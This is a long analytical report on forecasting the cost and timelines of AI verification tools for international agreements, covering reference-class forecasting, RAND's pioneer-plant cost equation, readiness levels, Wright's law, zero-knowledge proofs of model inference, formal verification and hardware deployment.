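The difficulty of choosing a class is called the reference class problem. It is severe for verification hardware because no class contains tools built for rival states to trust. An IT project seldom has to survive an attack by its own user. A spacecraft has to survive radiation and extreme temperatures, but these are not adversaries looking for weaknesses in its design.

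People can also pick the class that gives the answer they want. A sponsor could use real data on IT projects to defend the $30 million, while an opponent could use real data from HM Treasury to claim that the real cost is $90 million. A funder can limit this by asking both sides to agree on the classes and their weights before anyone calculates a result.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness Trap*, argue that planners are too quick to say that nothing like their project exists. The researchers asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate how unique their project was on a scale of 1 to 10. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points higher. The researchers found a similar earlier project in the same organisation or industry for each of the 59 projects rated 7 or more.

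This is good evidence that managers exaggerate how unusual their work is. It is weaker evidence that the belief causes the overruns, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude, because harder projects may both look more unusual and cost more. Still, neither complexity nor shifting requirements had a significant effect on its own in the study. The 59 projects were also ordinary IT work, including five that helped banks comply with regulations, so we can learn little from their lack of originality about a device that two hostile governments must both trust.

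The article's more useful example is a programme that no country had yet carried out. In 2004, a Swedish official needed to know how much to collect from the nuclear industry for closing its power plants. Flyvbjerg thought he couldn't help, because his data covered only transport. The official proposed using the transport overruns as a floor, assuming nuclear work would go at least as badly. Sweden could start collecting on that basis and raise the payments as it learned more.

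The same reasoning applies to IFP's programme. It is at an earlier stage than the projects in the three classes were when their planners made the estimates, and unlike them, it has an adversary. Both differences suggest larger overruns, so four years and $44 million is better read as a floor for the P50 than as a neutral estimate. Contrary evidence, such as a finished enclosure that another company is willing to license, could justify a lower figure.

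Flyvbjerg and colleagues also suggest breaking an unusual project into more familiar parts. The processor resembles other security chips, and the update mechanism resembles ordinary secure software, so companies that make these products may have useful records. The interlock resembles fewer existing products. Even good records for every part would not cover the work of joining them and of convincing two governments that neither has tampered with the assembled system. A technology maturity rating can narrow the estimate for some parts, but it doesn't supply the missing reference class either.

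For cost, a forecast with this much judgement in it is close to uninformative. The chance of finishing within $60 million is about 89% if the programme behaves like an IT project and 31% if it behaves like HM Treasury's equipment projects. A funder with exactly $60 million would learn little from those numbers, except that the choice of reference class deserves more research.

The forecast for time is more useful. Under each of the three classes, the programme has at most about a 31% chance of producing a prototype within three years. A negotiator who needs one by January 2030 should therefore have a fallback, such as physical inspection, whichever class fits best. The single estimate of three years would not have shown the need for a fallback. Planning around that estimate also involves a choice of class, because it assumes that the programme will do better than most of the projects on record.

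## Correcting an estimate by how mature the technology is

Reference-class forecasting applies the same correction to every project in the class, whether its engineers have built most of the parts before or none of them. Some researchers have instead tried to predict the error from features of the technology. The most detailed of these studies found that early estimates for chemical plants were worst when much of the technology was new and the estimators knew little about the project. If AI tools follow the same pattern, which nobody has tested, a chip registry would need a small correction and a flexHEG a large one.

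### The pioneer plants study

During the 1970s, cost estimates for plants that would make fuel from coal and shale kept rising, even after adjusting for inflation. The US Department of Energy paid RAND to find out why. Too few of these plants existed for a statistical study, so *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) uses records on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in the United States and Canada. The plants cost $7.5 billion in total, in 1980 dollars. Thirty-four firms supplied the records and made the final choice of plants.

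The cost analysis covers 106 estimates for 40 of the plants. Merrow and colleagues divided each estimate by the actual cost. This is the inverse of the overrun ratio, so a value of 0.5 means a plant cost twice its estimate. They first removed the effects of inflation, strikes, bad weather, new regulations and any changes owners chose to make to a plant's capacity or products.

Firms' cost estimates averaged 49% of the actual cost during research, 78% at the preliminary authorisation and 93% near the end of design. Firms had typically expected their estimates to be right on average, with a margin of about 40% either way during research and 5% near the end of design.

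Outside events explained only about a quarter of the total shortfall. The dispute over whether overruns come from bias or from changes in scope is partly about how to classify necessary changes. Merrow and colleagues counted a change as one of scope only if the owner could have declined it. If engineers had to add a unit to make the plant work, the extra cost counted as an estimating error. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, an earlier RAND review by Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979), used a broader category of "scope and system changes" and listed it among the main causes of error.

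### The equation for cost

The final equation starts at 1.12196 and adds or subtracts an amount for each feature of the plant and its estimate.

| Feature | Scale | Change in estimate ÷ actual cost, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of estimated cost in technology not yet used commercially | 0–100% | −0.00297 |
| Trouble with impurities during development, as rated by the firm's engineers | 0–5 | −0.02125 |
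| Number of linked process steps | 1 or more | −0.01137 |
| Share of three easily forgotten items that the estimate includes | 0–100% | +0.00111 |
| Project definition, if the process has finished R&D | 2 (full) to 8 (none) | −0.04011 |
| Project definition, if the process is still in R&D | 2 (full) to 8 (none) | −0.06361 |

The three items are land, initial stocks and the staff a plant needs before it opens. Project definition combines how complete the design was with how much the engineers knew about the site, including its soil and the environmental and safety rules. Only one of the two definition rows applies to a given estimate.

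The equation accounts for 83% of the variation in the ratio, with a standard error of 0.083. Its prediction was within 5 percentage points of the actual ratio for 47% of the estimates and within 10 points for 83%.

The next table applies it to four hypothetical plants, each estimated to cost $100 million. All four have the sample's average values for impurities, process steps and included items. "Mostly new" means that 80% of the estimated cost is in unproven technology. A well-defined project scores 3 and a poorly defined one scores 7.

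| Plant | Estimate ÷ actual cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, well defined | 0.93 | $108 million |
| Standard, poorly defined | 0.77 | $130 million |
| Mostly new, well defined, R&D finished | 0.69 | $145 million |
| Mostly new, poorly defined, still in R&D | 0.37 | $274 million |

New technology and poor project definition together make an estimate far less accurate than either does alone. A firm with a mostly new design can still improve the definition by finishing the research and studying the site before it relies on an estimate. A later estimate for the same plant would usually be higher, which is one reason it would need less correction.

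One standard error either way gives a range of about $223 million to $354 million for the last plant's cost. That range is probably too narrow, because Merrow and colleagues fitted the equation and measured its accuracy on the same 40 plants. Many plants contributed several estimates, which are not independent. The firms also rated their trouble with impurities when they already knew how the project had gone. Merrow and colleagues advise firms to fit a similar equation to their own records before relying on the coefficients.

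The equation doesn't cover estimates that managers had pushed down, because Merrow and colleagues left them out of the analysis. In several cases, managers rejected an estimate as too high, and the estimators cut the contingency or chose more optimistic assumptions. The reduced estimates were routinely further from the actual cost than the ones they replaced. A funder who knows that a proposer trimmed a budget to win approval should therefore expect a larger error than the equation gives.

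### A plant that opens but does not work

Staying within budget helps little if the plant produces less than its owners planned. Firms usually assumed a new plant would run at 85–95% of its design capacity, but 22 of the 43 plants with production records were still below 85% in their second six months of operation.

Merrow and colleagues fitted another equation to these records:

production as a percentage of capacity = 85.77 − 9.69 × new steps + 0.33 × percentage of flow equations based on data from earlier plants − 4.12 × waste-handling difficulty (0–5) − 17.91 if the plant processes solids

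The flow equations describe how much material and energy enter and leave each step. This equation explains 90% of the variation, with a standard error of 9.3 percentage points. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of capacity, while those with new steps averaged 66%.

Among measures of newness, the share of cost in new technology best predicted cost, but the number of new steps better predicted production. A cheap step can stop a plant as completely as an expensive one. Similarly, a flexHEG's seal may be a small part of its price, but if the seal gives frequent false alarms, operators will have to keep stopping expensive chips to investigate.

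Merrow and colleagues counted a technology as proven only once it had been used commercially, so a successful pilot plant was not enough. They also found no link between building development facilities and more accurate estimates, although missing data weakened that test. They recommend that a demonstration plant use equipment the same size as the commercial plant's. A trial of an AI verification tool on one rack may therefore leave much of the uncertainty about using it across a whole data centre.

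Neither equation predicts delays. The plants' R&D took 25 months on average and ranged from zero to 170 months. Several of the plants with the longest delays had owners who had rushed the early stages. RAND later studied delays separately in *Understanding process plant schedule slippage and startup costs* (Myers, Shangraw and Devey, 1986).

### Spacecraft and weapons

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has long blamed delays in military space programmes on low technology readiness levels (TRLs). Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, examined this claim statistically by modelling a spacecraft's delay as a function of its average TRL. Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, later re-examined their claims about readiness,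 schedule risk and the probability distributions of delays.

An average maturity level can hide a tool's least mature part. Suppose one tool has three parts at level 6, and another has parts at levels 9, 7 and 2. Both average 6, but the second tool can't be ready until engineers have taken its weakest part through nearly the whole scale. Dubos and Saleh addressed this problem in later work by treating a spacecraft as a portfolio of instruments and considering how many there are, how mature each one is and how much their levels differ.

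GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examines what happens when the US military tries to develop immature technology quickly. The middle tier of acquisition is a pathway meant to let programmes produce a prototype or field a weapon within five years. According to SimIS's *GAO* (2026), a company's summary of the findings, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered rapid prototyping between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. Seven of the eight current programmes still had some immature technology.

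Some of these programmes have delayed delivery because their technology needed more time to mature. Among the larger conventional programmes, the average time to deliver a weapon is now about 12 years. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that this average may be optimistic, because several programmes have delayed important milestones or have not set new delivery dates. The 12 years are the total time to delivery, which the headline of Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) wrongly presents as a delay. Army Times also reports that costs rose in 46 of 72 programmes, by $122 billion in total, and fell in 16, by $47 billion.

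These figures show that starting with immature technology is common, but they don't measure how much delay it causes. Programmes that begin with new technology may also be more ambitious in other ways. Still, the auditors' explanation agrees with RAND's results from a very different industry.

GAO recommended that rapid programmes either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Department of Defense agreed. IFP's three-year programme for verification hardware would fit this advice, because it would develop the technology before anyone tried to deploy it. A treaty that set a date for installing flexHEGs before that programme had finished would go against the advice.

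### Three AI tools at different levels

A chip registry would give each advanced AI chip a unique identity and track it from factory to destruction. Ansari puts registries at TRL 4–6, which means they need engineering but no basic research. Governments can already track chip shipments through customs data. The least mature part is a method of identifying chips by tiny physical differences between them, and its security still needs research.

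The entry in Ansari's list closest to recomputation is proof-of-training, at TRL 2–3. In proof-of-training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and a verifier reruns some of the training between copies to check that the results match. Amodo's one-rack system would be further along, at about TRL 4 once it runs.

Ansari rates flexHEGs at TRL 2–3 as well, and the existing power-measuring prototype doesn't raise that rating. The design isn't settled. Petrie and Aarne describe seven broad options, from using the security features of existing chips to adding a new chiplet.

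RAND's equation can turn these differences into a rough comparison, though most of the inputs are judgements. Impurities have no clear counterpart in computer hardware, so the calculation keeps impurities and the included items at the plants' averages.

| | Chip registry | Recomputation pilot | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness level | 4–6 | About 4 | 2–3 |
| Assumed share of cost in new technology | 10% | 50% | 80% |
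| Assumed number of linked parts | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Assumed project definition | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Still in R&D | No | Yes | Yes |
| Estimate ÷ actual cost | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Overrun ratio | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

A $20 million estimate would become about $23 million for the registry, $34 million for the recomputation pilot and $52 million for the flexHEG. The ranking of the three tools is more reliable than the amounts. For example, if only 60% of the flexHEG's cost were in new technology, its overrun ratio would fall from 2.6 to about 2.3, still well above the ratios for the other two.

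These ratios apply to the cost of building and installing a tool. The flexHEG's ratio of 2.6 is therefore more relevant to the hypothetical $400 million for two million devices, which would become about $1 billion. It is not a correction for IFP's $30 million research budget, because Merrow and colleagues generally left R&D spending out of their figures.

The registry's small correction also covers only the technical work, not the wait for governments to agree to inspections.

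### What a readiness level leaves out

The TRL scale is ordinal, so it ranks stages without measuring the distance between them. Moving a flexHEG from level 3 to 4 means getting its parts to work together on a laboratory bench. Moving it from 6 to 7 means running it in a working data centre, which requires the owner's permission and may require a new design for cooling or power. One of these steps could take six months and the other three years.

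A formula that subtracts a fixed amount of delay for each maturity level wrongly treats the steps between levels as equal. Researchers could instead calculate a separate overrun for projects that started at each level. With 20 projects for each of the nine levels, they would need 180 finished projects, far more than the field of AI verification has. Until such records exist, a list of the remaining tests, with a time and cost for each, is more informative than the maturity level alone.

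Developers also tend to rate parts one at a time, and mature parts may not work together. Systems engineers have therefore proposed integration readiness levels, a scale for rating each connection between two parts, from a basic description of the link up to proven use. The four parts of IFP's hardware have up to six such connections, so the method would at least show which connections nobody has tried.

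Some engineers go further and multiply the two kinds of rating to get a system readiness level. This repeats the mistake of treating ordinal levels as quantities, and the combined score is less useful than the separate ratings. A part at level 4 with a connection at level 6 gets the same product, 24, as a part at level 6 with a connection at level 4, although the remaining work could be quite different.

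The evidence that integration causes overruns is also weaker than engineers might expect. Merrow and colleagues counted how often each plant linked proven steps in a way no commercial plant had before. The count was not significantly related to cost error and did not improve their prediction of production. This is reassuring for a recomputation system made from standard servers and network equipment, but less so for a flexHEG, because most of its parts are unproven too and an attacker can look for weaknesses where they join.

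The scale's most serious omission is whether a tool has survived an attack. Intel's SGX, a confidential computing feature that protects code and data inside a processor, reached the market and so would rate level 9 as a product, but researchers then found a series of ways to break its protection. Similarly, software that recognises AI training from a computer's power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

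Ansari gives this software two ratings, deployable where operators cooperate and near-term where they may cheat. Verifiers could extend this to every tool by rating each one against the three kinds of attacker he describes: companies avoiding rules, well-funded groups outside government, and states. They should also record which attacks each rating covers.

A cost estimate can also be too low if the design later needs protection against stronger attackers. One proposal for controlling AI chips would spread thousands of small security blocks, of about 40,000 transistors each, across every chip. Ansari thinks the blocks would need more transistors to protect against attackers who read secrets from power use or disturb the chip's voltage. An estimate based on the original block would leave out the cost of that protection.

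## Forecasting running costs

Research budgets usually overrun, but the price of each device and the cost of operating it often fall further than people expect. Manufacturers learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, and programmers find faster ways to do the same calculation. A forecaster who raised estimates of these costs the way they would for research budgets could rule out a tool that would soon be affordable.

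### Wright's law

In 1936, Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Economists now apply his law to many other products:

C(x) = C(1)·x^(−b)

C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of the xth, and b measures how quickly the cost falls. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the fraction by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If b is 0.322, the learning rate is 20%.

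Suppose the first flexHEG off a production line costs $10,000 and the learning rate is 20%, meaning that the unit cost falls by 20% each time the total number made doubles. The second device costs $8,000 and the fourth $6,400. Reaching two million devices takes about 21 doublings, so the last one would cost about $94 and the whole run about $276 million. With a learning rate of 10%, the last device would cost about $1,100 and the run $2.6 billion. Nobody can measure the rate until a factory has made a fair number of devices, so an early forecast of the total could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

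The law can't predict when the first unit will be built. Its curve plots price against units made, not years, and starts at x = 1, after all the research is over, so it looks the same whether the invention took three years or thirty. Even once production has begun, forecasting the price in a given year requires predicting how many units will have been made by then. For a verification tool, that number depends mostly on whether governments require the tool.

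### How well the formula predicts

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and solar power. They fitted each formula to the data available up to an earlier year, then compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate. One of the more complicated formulas fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

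The two leading formulas perform alike because production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially. If a product's cost falls by 10% a year and its cumulative production doubles every two years, the cost falls by 19% per doubling (1 − 0.9²), and both formulas fit equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law had only a slight advantage and that the two formulas usually erred in the same direction. Averaging their forecasts would therefore add little accuracy.

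The similarity matters to a government that wants to order a million devices early to bring the price down. Its plan works only if producing more devices lowers their cost. If costs fall mainly because materials and methods improve over time, the government would buy a million expensive devices and gain little.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust such forecasts at different horizons. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which moves by an average amount each year plus a random shock. Later years don't cancel a shock, so errors accumulate. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the forecast error is:

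K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the true trend. With K at 0.1 and ten years of past changes, a typical one-year forecast is off by about 11%. A typical ten-year forecast is off by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. Real errors are larger, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another.

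### Solar panels and nuclear plants

Solar power is a well-known case where forecasts were too pessimistic. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) found that most energy-economy models had overestimated the cost of renewable energy and underestimated how quickly people would install it. Their study covers more than 2,900 projections of solar costs between 2010 and 2020, according to CleanTechnica's *Just The Facts* (2022). On average, the projections had costs falling by 2.6% a year, and none had them falling by more than 6%. Costs fell by 15% a year, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Faster transitions to clean energy are also cheaper*.

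Over ten years, the cost of a $100 system would have fallen to $77 on the average projection and $54 on the most optimistic one. It actually fell 15% a year, to $20. Existing data could have supported a better forecast, since solar modules had been getting about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. Way and colleagues instead base their forecasts on such past trends, using a method they checked against the records of more than 50 technologies. Extrapolation can still be too pessimistic, however. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which both experts and formulas predicted slower cost declines than occurred.

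Nuclear power, by contrast, became more expensive. Farmer and Lafond compare it with solar power because both began in the 1950s. By 2013, a watt of solar capacity had become about 2,330 times cheaper, while electricity from American nuclear plants had become two or three times more expensive. For several decades, forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

The number of repetitions explains much of the difference. A solar factory makes the same small panel millions of times, so engineers can try an improvement and measure the result within a week. A utility builds a few reactors over decades, on different sites and under changing safety rules, and many of the workers have left before the next one starts. The Model T Ford was also mass-produced, and *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) reports that its costs followed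 Wright's law quite well. The price of coal, a commodity, has shown no long-term trend in 150 years.

Network taps, power meters and enclosures are small products that factories could make in large numbers, so their unit prices should fall. Enclosure prices would fall less if every new generation of AI chips needed a different enclosure, because manufacturers would lose some of what they had learned. Secure data centres where two governments re-run each other's workloads are more like nuclear reactors. Building more of them would probably reduce costs less, because each would need its own site, negotiations and perhaps design.

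Nagy and colleagues could only include technologies with at least ten years of production data, so their database leaves out products that failed early. A forecaster who applies the average learning rate from such a database to a new tool is assuming that the tool will succeed.

### What a cryptographic proof of AI covers

Zero-knowledge proofs are the tool whose usefulness depends most on running costs. A model's provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a cryptographic fingerprint like the one used in recomputation. After the model answers a prompt, the provider generates a proof that the committed weights produced that reply from that prompt.

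Ordinary AI chips use rounded decimal arithmetic, and their results can change slightly depending on how they group their work. The provider therefore has to replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers, so that every step has only one right answer. It then writes the steps as equations, mostly for multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices, and shows that all the intermediate results satisfy the equations.

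A verifier can check such a multiplication without repeating it. To test whether A × B = C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r, multiplies it by A and then by B, and compares the result with r × C. For matrices with n rows and columns, this takes about n² steps, while the usual method of multiplying them takes about n³. If the random numbers are drawn from about two billion values, a false C passes with a probability of at most one in two billion. Proof systems use more elaborate checks of the same kind, called sumchecks, and look up the remaining calculations in agreed tables.

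The provider has much more work to do. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the arithmetic is poorly suited to AI chips and that the proof must account for every intermediate value. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that one proof of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) on a model with 32 billion parameters involves about 600 billion such values.

### Proving times from 2024 to 2026

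The first systems of this kind handled convolutional networks, which are mostly used for images and were much smaller than today's language models. The table starts with zkLLM, which extended the method to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. To make the proving times comparable, the fourth column divides them by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters in billions. For FlashProve, the parameter count includes only the parameters the model uses for each token.

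| System | Model size | Reported proving time and hardware | Time per token per billion parameters | Overhead over an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 s for 2,048 tokens, one A100 chip | 30 ms | Roughly 2,400 times (estimate) |
| zkGPT (2025) | 0.12 billion | 21.8 s for about 32 tokens, server processor | 5,500 ms | Not given |
| DeepProve (2026) | 0.12 billion | 0.34 s per token at best, server processor | 2,800 ms | Not given |
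| Attestable (August 2026) | 31 billion | 0.019 s per token, one H100 chip | 0.6 ms | Not given |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400 billion, 16 billion in use | 223 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens, one H100 chip | 0.56 ms | 72–94 times |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32.5 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens, one RTX PRO 6000 chip | 0.69 ms | 50 times, or about 90 against a faster engine |

The zkLLM overhead is based on the assumption that the same chip would run the model in about a third of a second, at half the chip's peak speed. Attestable's figure comes from the company's own blog. The company calls its results alpha, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, and has not published its code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

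The closest thing to a comparison on one model is between FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic, and an earlier system called VerInf. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on a 400-billion-parameter model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). On the same model, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second, so 1,000 tokens take about 9 seconds. That is more than 5,000 times faster, although the two tests may have used different hardware.

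Most of the 110 tokens per second are prompt tokens. By default, each FlashProve proof certifies only the next token after a window of 1,024. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites 58.8 seconds for one such proof, against about 9 seconds each when the system handles 24 together. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Anthropic measured no difference in speed.

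Misreading a unit can also make a forecast far too pessimistic. zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens, plus 986 seconds to commit to the model, which is needed only once per model. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that multiplies both times by 2,000, giving 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply and 23 days for the commitment. One pass over the finished text can in principle check every token in it, so a better estimate would have been about half an hour for the first reply and 13 minutes for each one after that.

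### What an 80-fold overhead would buy

IFP's objection to the expense of these proofs still holds if a company has to prove every reply. At an overhead of 80 times, the company would need 81 times as much computing. The sums of money can be small. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, but the ordinary run costs only about 0.13 cents on the same chip.

Checking a sample takes far less computing. With 1% more computing, a company could prove one reply in 8,000. If it sends a million replies a day, that makes 125 proofs a day, or 300 in less than three days. Checking 300 random replies would very probably expose an operator who falsifies 1% of its work. At FlashProve's speed, a verifier could check a day's proofs in about 35 minutes on a 24-thread processor. The company would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones the verifier will pick.

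*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples within a single run instead. The system splits a model with 70 billion parameters into 163 chunks, fixes the values passed between them, and proves only five chunks, three of them chosen at random. A provider who cheats in just one chunk therefore has only about a 2% chance of being caught. Sealing and proving took 1,259 seconds, but running the whole-number version of the model on an ordinary processor took about 37 times as long, so a forecast based on the proving time alone would have missed nearly all of the running time.

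The overhead also leaves out the cost of replacing the model. The top choice of Solberg's whole-number version differs from the original model's at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version differs less often, but none of 192 replies from an ordinary version of its model matched FlashProve's at every position. This is expected, because with a 7% chance of a difference at each token, a 50-token reply matches throughout less than 3% of the time. A provider therefore has to serve the whole-number model to its customers, and Solberg's runs at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version under heavy load.

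Accepting a weaker guarantee can save more computation than years of technical progress. Merbaum and colleagues avoid almost all the extra work for the provider by having the user check the large multiplications directly, which requires public weights. With their system, a laptop received 7 to 15 checked tokens per second from the same 400-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the provider's work from 388 seconds to a few milliseconds by testing samples of a model's internal values and relying on weaker assumptions. Sable also saves work by not hiding the weights, which its proofs would reveal after about 20,000 uses. None of these shortcuts suits a company that wants to keep its weights secret from a determined rival.

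### Whether the trend reaches frontier models

The series does not support a numerical forecast for frontier models. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data on the same unit, whereas these figures cover two years and different models, chips and security levels. Xia and colleagues warn that the published costs are not directly comparable. The time per token rises in the middle of the table because the zkGPT and DeepProve teams used ordinary processors and tiny models.

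Extrapolating from past improvements gives a forecast that is very unlikely to be right. Between zkLLM and FlashProve, the normalised time fell by a factor of about 54, or one halving every five months. If the overhead kept halving at that rate, it would fall from 80 times to one by the middle of 2029. A proof would then cost no more than the run it certifies, even though the provider has to run the model, commit to all the intermediate values and then prove the equations.

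Some of the fall also came from better chips. For short texts, Solberg's next steps are to merge many small checks into fewer large ones and to move more of the arithmetic onto the AI chip, but he doesn't estimate the savings. He expects a separate refinement to save 2–4%. Larger savings may come from new hardware. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 accelerators for cryptographic proofs and found only three that anyone had tested on an AI model, all on convolutional networks. That leaves room for improvement, but a past trend in software is not a basis for estimating how much.

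Long texts are another obstacle. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. A model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work for that step grows with the square of the length. Solberg's system took 57% longer on one sequence of 16,384 tokens than on four sequences of 4,096, and it ran out of memory on a sequence of 32,000. A frontier lab may also object that FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture.

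A treaty on AI development would need evidence about training, and proofs of training are much further from practical use. Xia and colleagues report a system that proves one step of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a small add-on to a finished model. The proof takes about 1,000 times as much computing as the step itself. At that rate, proving a three-month training run on the same hardware would take about 250 years. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a faster audit, which took 131 seconds for the largest model tested, with 13 billion parameters. It certifies that a finished model reaches a stated score on inputs the auditor chooses, but it doesn't show how much computing was used to train the model.

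By November 2026, one chip could prove replies from a model with 400 billion parameters. Readers of the 18-day estimate would have thought this absurd a year earlier. A negotiator could reasonably plan for sampled proofs of short replies, but not for proofs of training.

### Proofs about software

Verification tools also run on software that must be free of exploitable mistakes. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, with a proof assistant such as Lean or Coq checking each step. Part of the cost of formal verification is a running cost, because developers who change the program have to repair the proof.

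The usual yardstick is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that proving its roughly 8,700 lines of C code correct had taken about 20 person-years. About nine of those went into reusable tools and methods. The remaining 11 come to a little over two hours per line, or about $320 at the $250,000 per person-year assumed earlier. The team expected a similar second kernel to need only about six person-years. That drop would fit Wright's law, but it was a prediction, not a measured result, and it covered only one repetition.

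AI systems have since made some kinds of proof much cheaper. Anthropic used AI agents to translate Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. SiliconANGLE reports that this took 11 days, while mathematicians had expected it to take several years. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and produced 6 billion tokens, which would cost $90,000 at an assumed $15 per million tokens, or about $3 per theorem. This excludes the cost of a failed first attempt.

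That result is impressive, but it can't be used to estimate a price per line of software. The agents started from a published proof that mathematicians had checked for decades, and the theorem fits in one sentence. A new program has no existing proof and no agreed statement of what it should do.

Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes work closer to AI verification. The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to formalise in Lean the main theorems from thirty pages of new arguments that nobody had yet peer-reviewed. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but no substitute for a thorough review. Succinct also ran the trial itself, on its own work.

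Weaker models can make proofs look cheaper than they are. In the pilot study *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B used about one minute of chip time for each of its eight successful proofs, or about 4 cents at $2.50 per chip-hour. DeepSeek succeeded once in 100 attempts, and two other models each produced more than 300,000 tokens without success. The theorems a model proves are probably the easier ones, so multiplying 4 cents by the number of theorems in a project would give a budget that is far too low.

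### Deciding what to prove

A proof assistant can check that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one people needed. For example, Anthropic and its collaborators proved the security properties of the FlashProve protocol in Lean, but Solberg points out that if the provider cuts a reply short, it still passes as a shorter reply. The theorem is too weak for a safety evaluator who needs the whole reply.

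The theorem may also describe something other than the running program. FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and working code, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the three agree, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). People still have to read the Lean statements, and no formal proof covers the program that generates the proofs. The 2009 proof of seL4 similarly depended on the hardware working correctly. A flexHEG with perfectly verified software could still leak its key through its power use.

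The budget for an AI verification tool should list the proof and the specification separately. If the control software for a flexHEG had 10,000 lines, the proof would cost about $3.2 million at seL4's rate, or about $320,000 if AI did nine-tenths of the work for almost nothing. Two governments would still have to agree on what counts as a prohibited training run and turn that into a precise specification. Ten experts working on this for a year would cost $2.5 million, and cheaper proofs would not reduce that cost. If the governments later changed the rule, AI might repair the proof in days, but the experts on both sides would have to read the new specification themselves before either government could rely on it.

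## From working prototype to tools installed in most data centres

After correction for the record of similar projects, the P50 date for a prototype of IFP's verification hardware is about the end of 2030, and the P80 date is early 2033. These dates cover only the prototype. Engineers would then have to make the hardware hard to break, and outsiders would have to test it. Chip companies would have to design it into their products, factories would have to mass-produce it, and technicians would have to install it. Governments would also have to make owners accept it. Published estimates often leave out these stages or allow very little time for them.

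### From the laboratory to the production line

Hardening a prototype means removing its weaknesses. Its builders left some in as shortcuts, such as the ports engineers use to inspect a chip while it runs, and attackers find others. Hardening takes 18 months on average, given the odds assumed earlier for each nine-month round of attack and repair.

Independent testing takes months even when the design is sound, because few laboratories can do it. Companies that sell encryption products to the US government have commonly waited more than a year for the required checks, and those products don't have to satisfy a rival government as well. Testers also need to find out whether the tool gives attackers a new way into the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* opposes compulsory location checks mainly because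 they could do this.

After testing, the tool has to fit the chip companies' release schedules. Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips roughly once a year and settles each design long before the chips go on sale. A tool that passes its tests a month after a design is settled has to wait for the next generation. If the date of passing is unrelated to Nvidia's schedule, the average wait is six months. The redesign adds to this wait, and Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for it.

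Both governments would have to trust the factory too. Their inspectors could pick finished devices at random and take them apart. As with recomputation, if 1% of the devices had been secretly altered, a sample of 300 would very probably include at least one of them, and destroying the sample would cost only $60,000 at $200 per device. Recognising an alteration to a few transistors among millions is much harder, and sampling doesn't help unless inspectors can do it.

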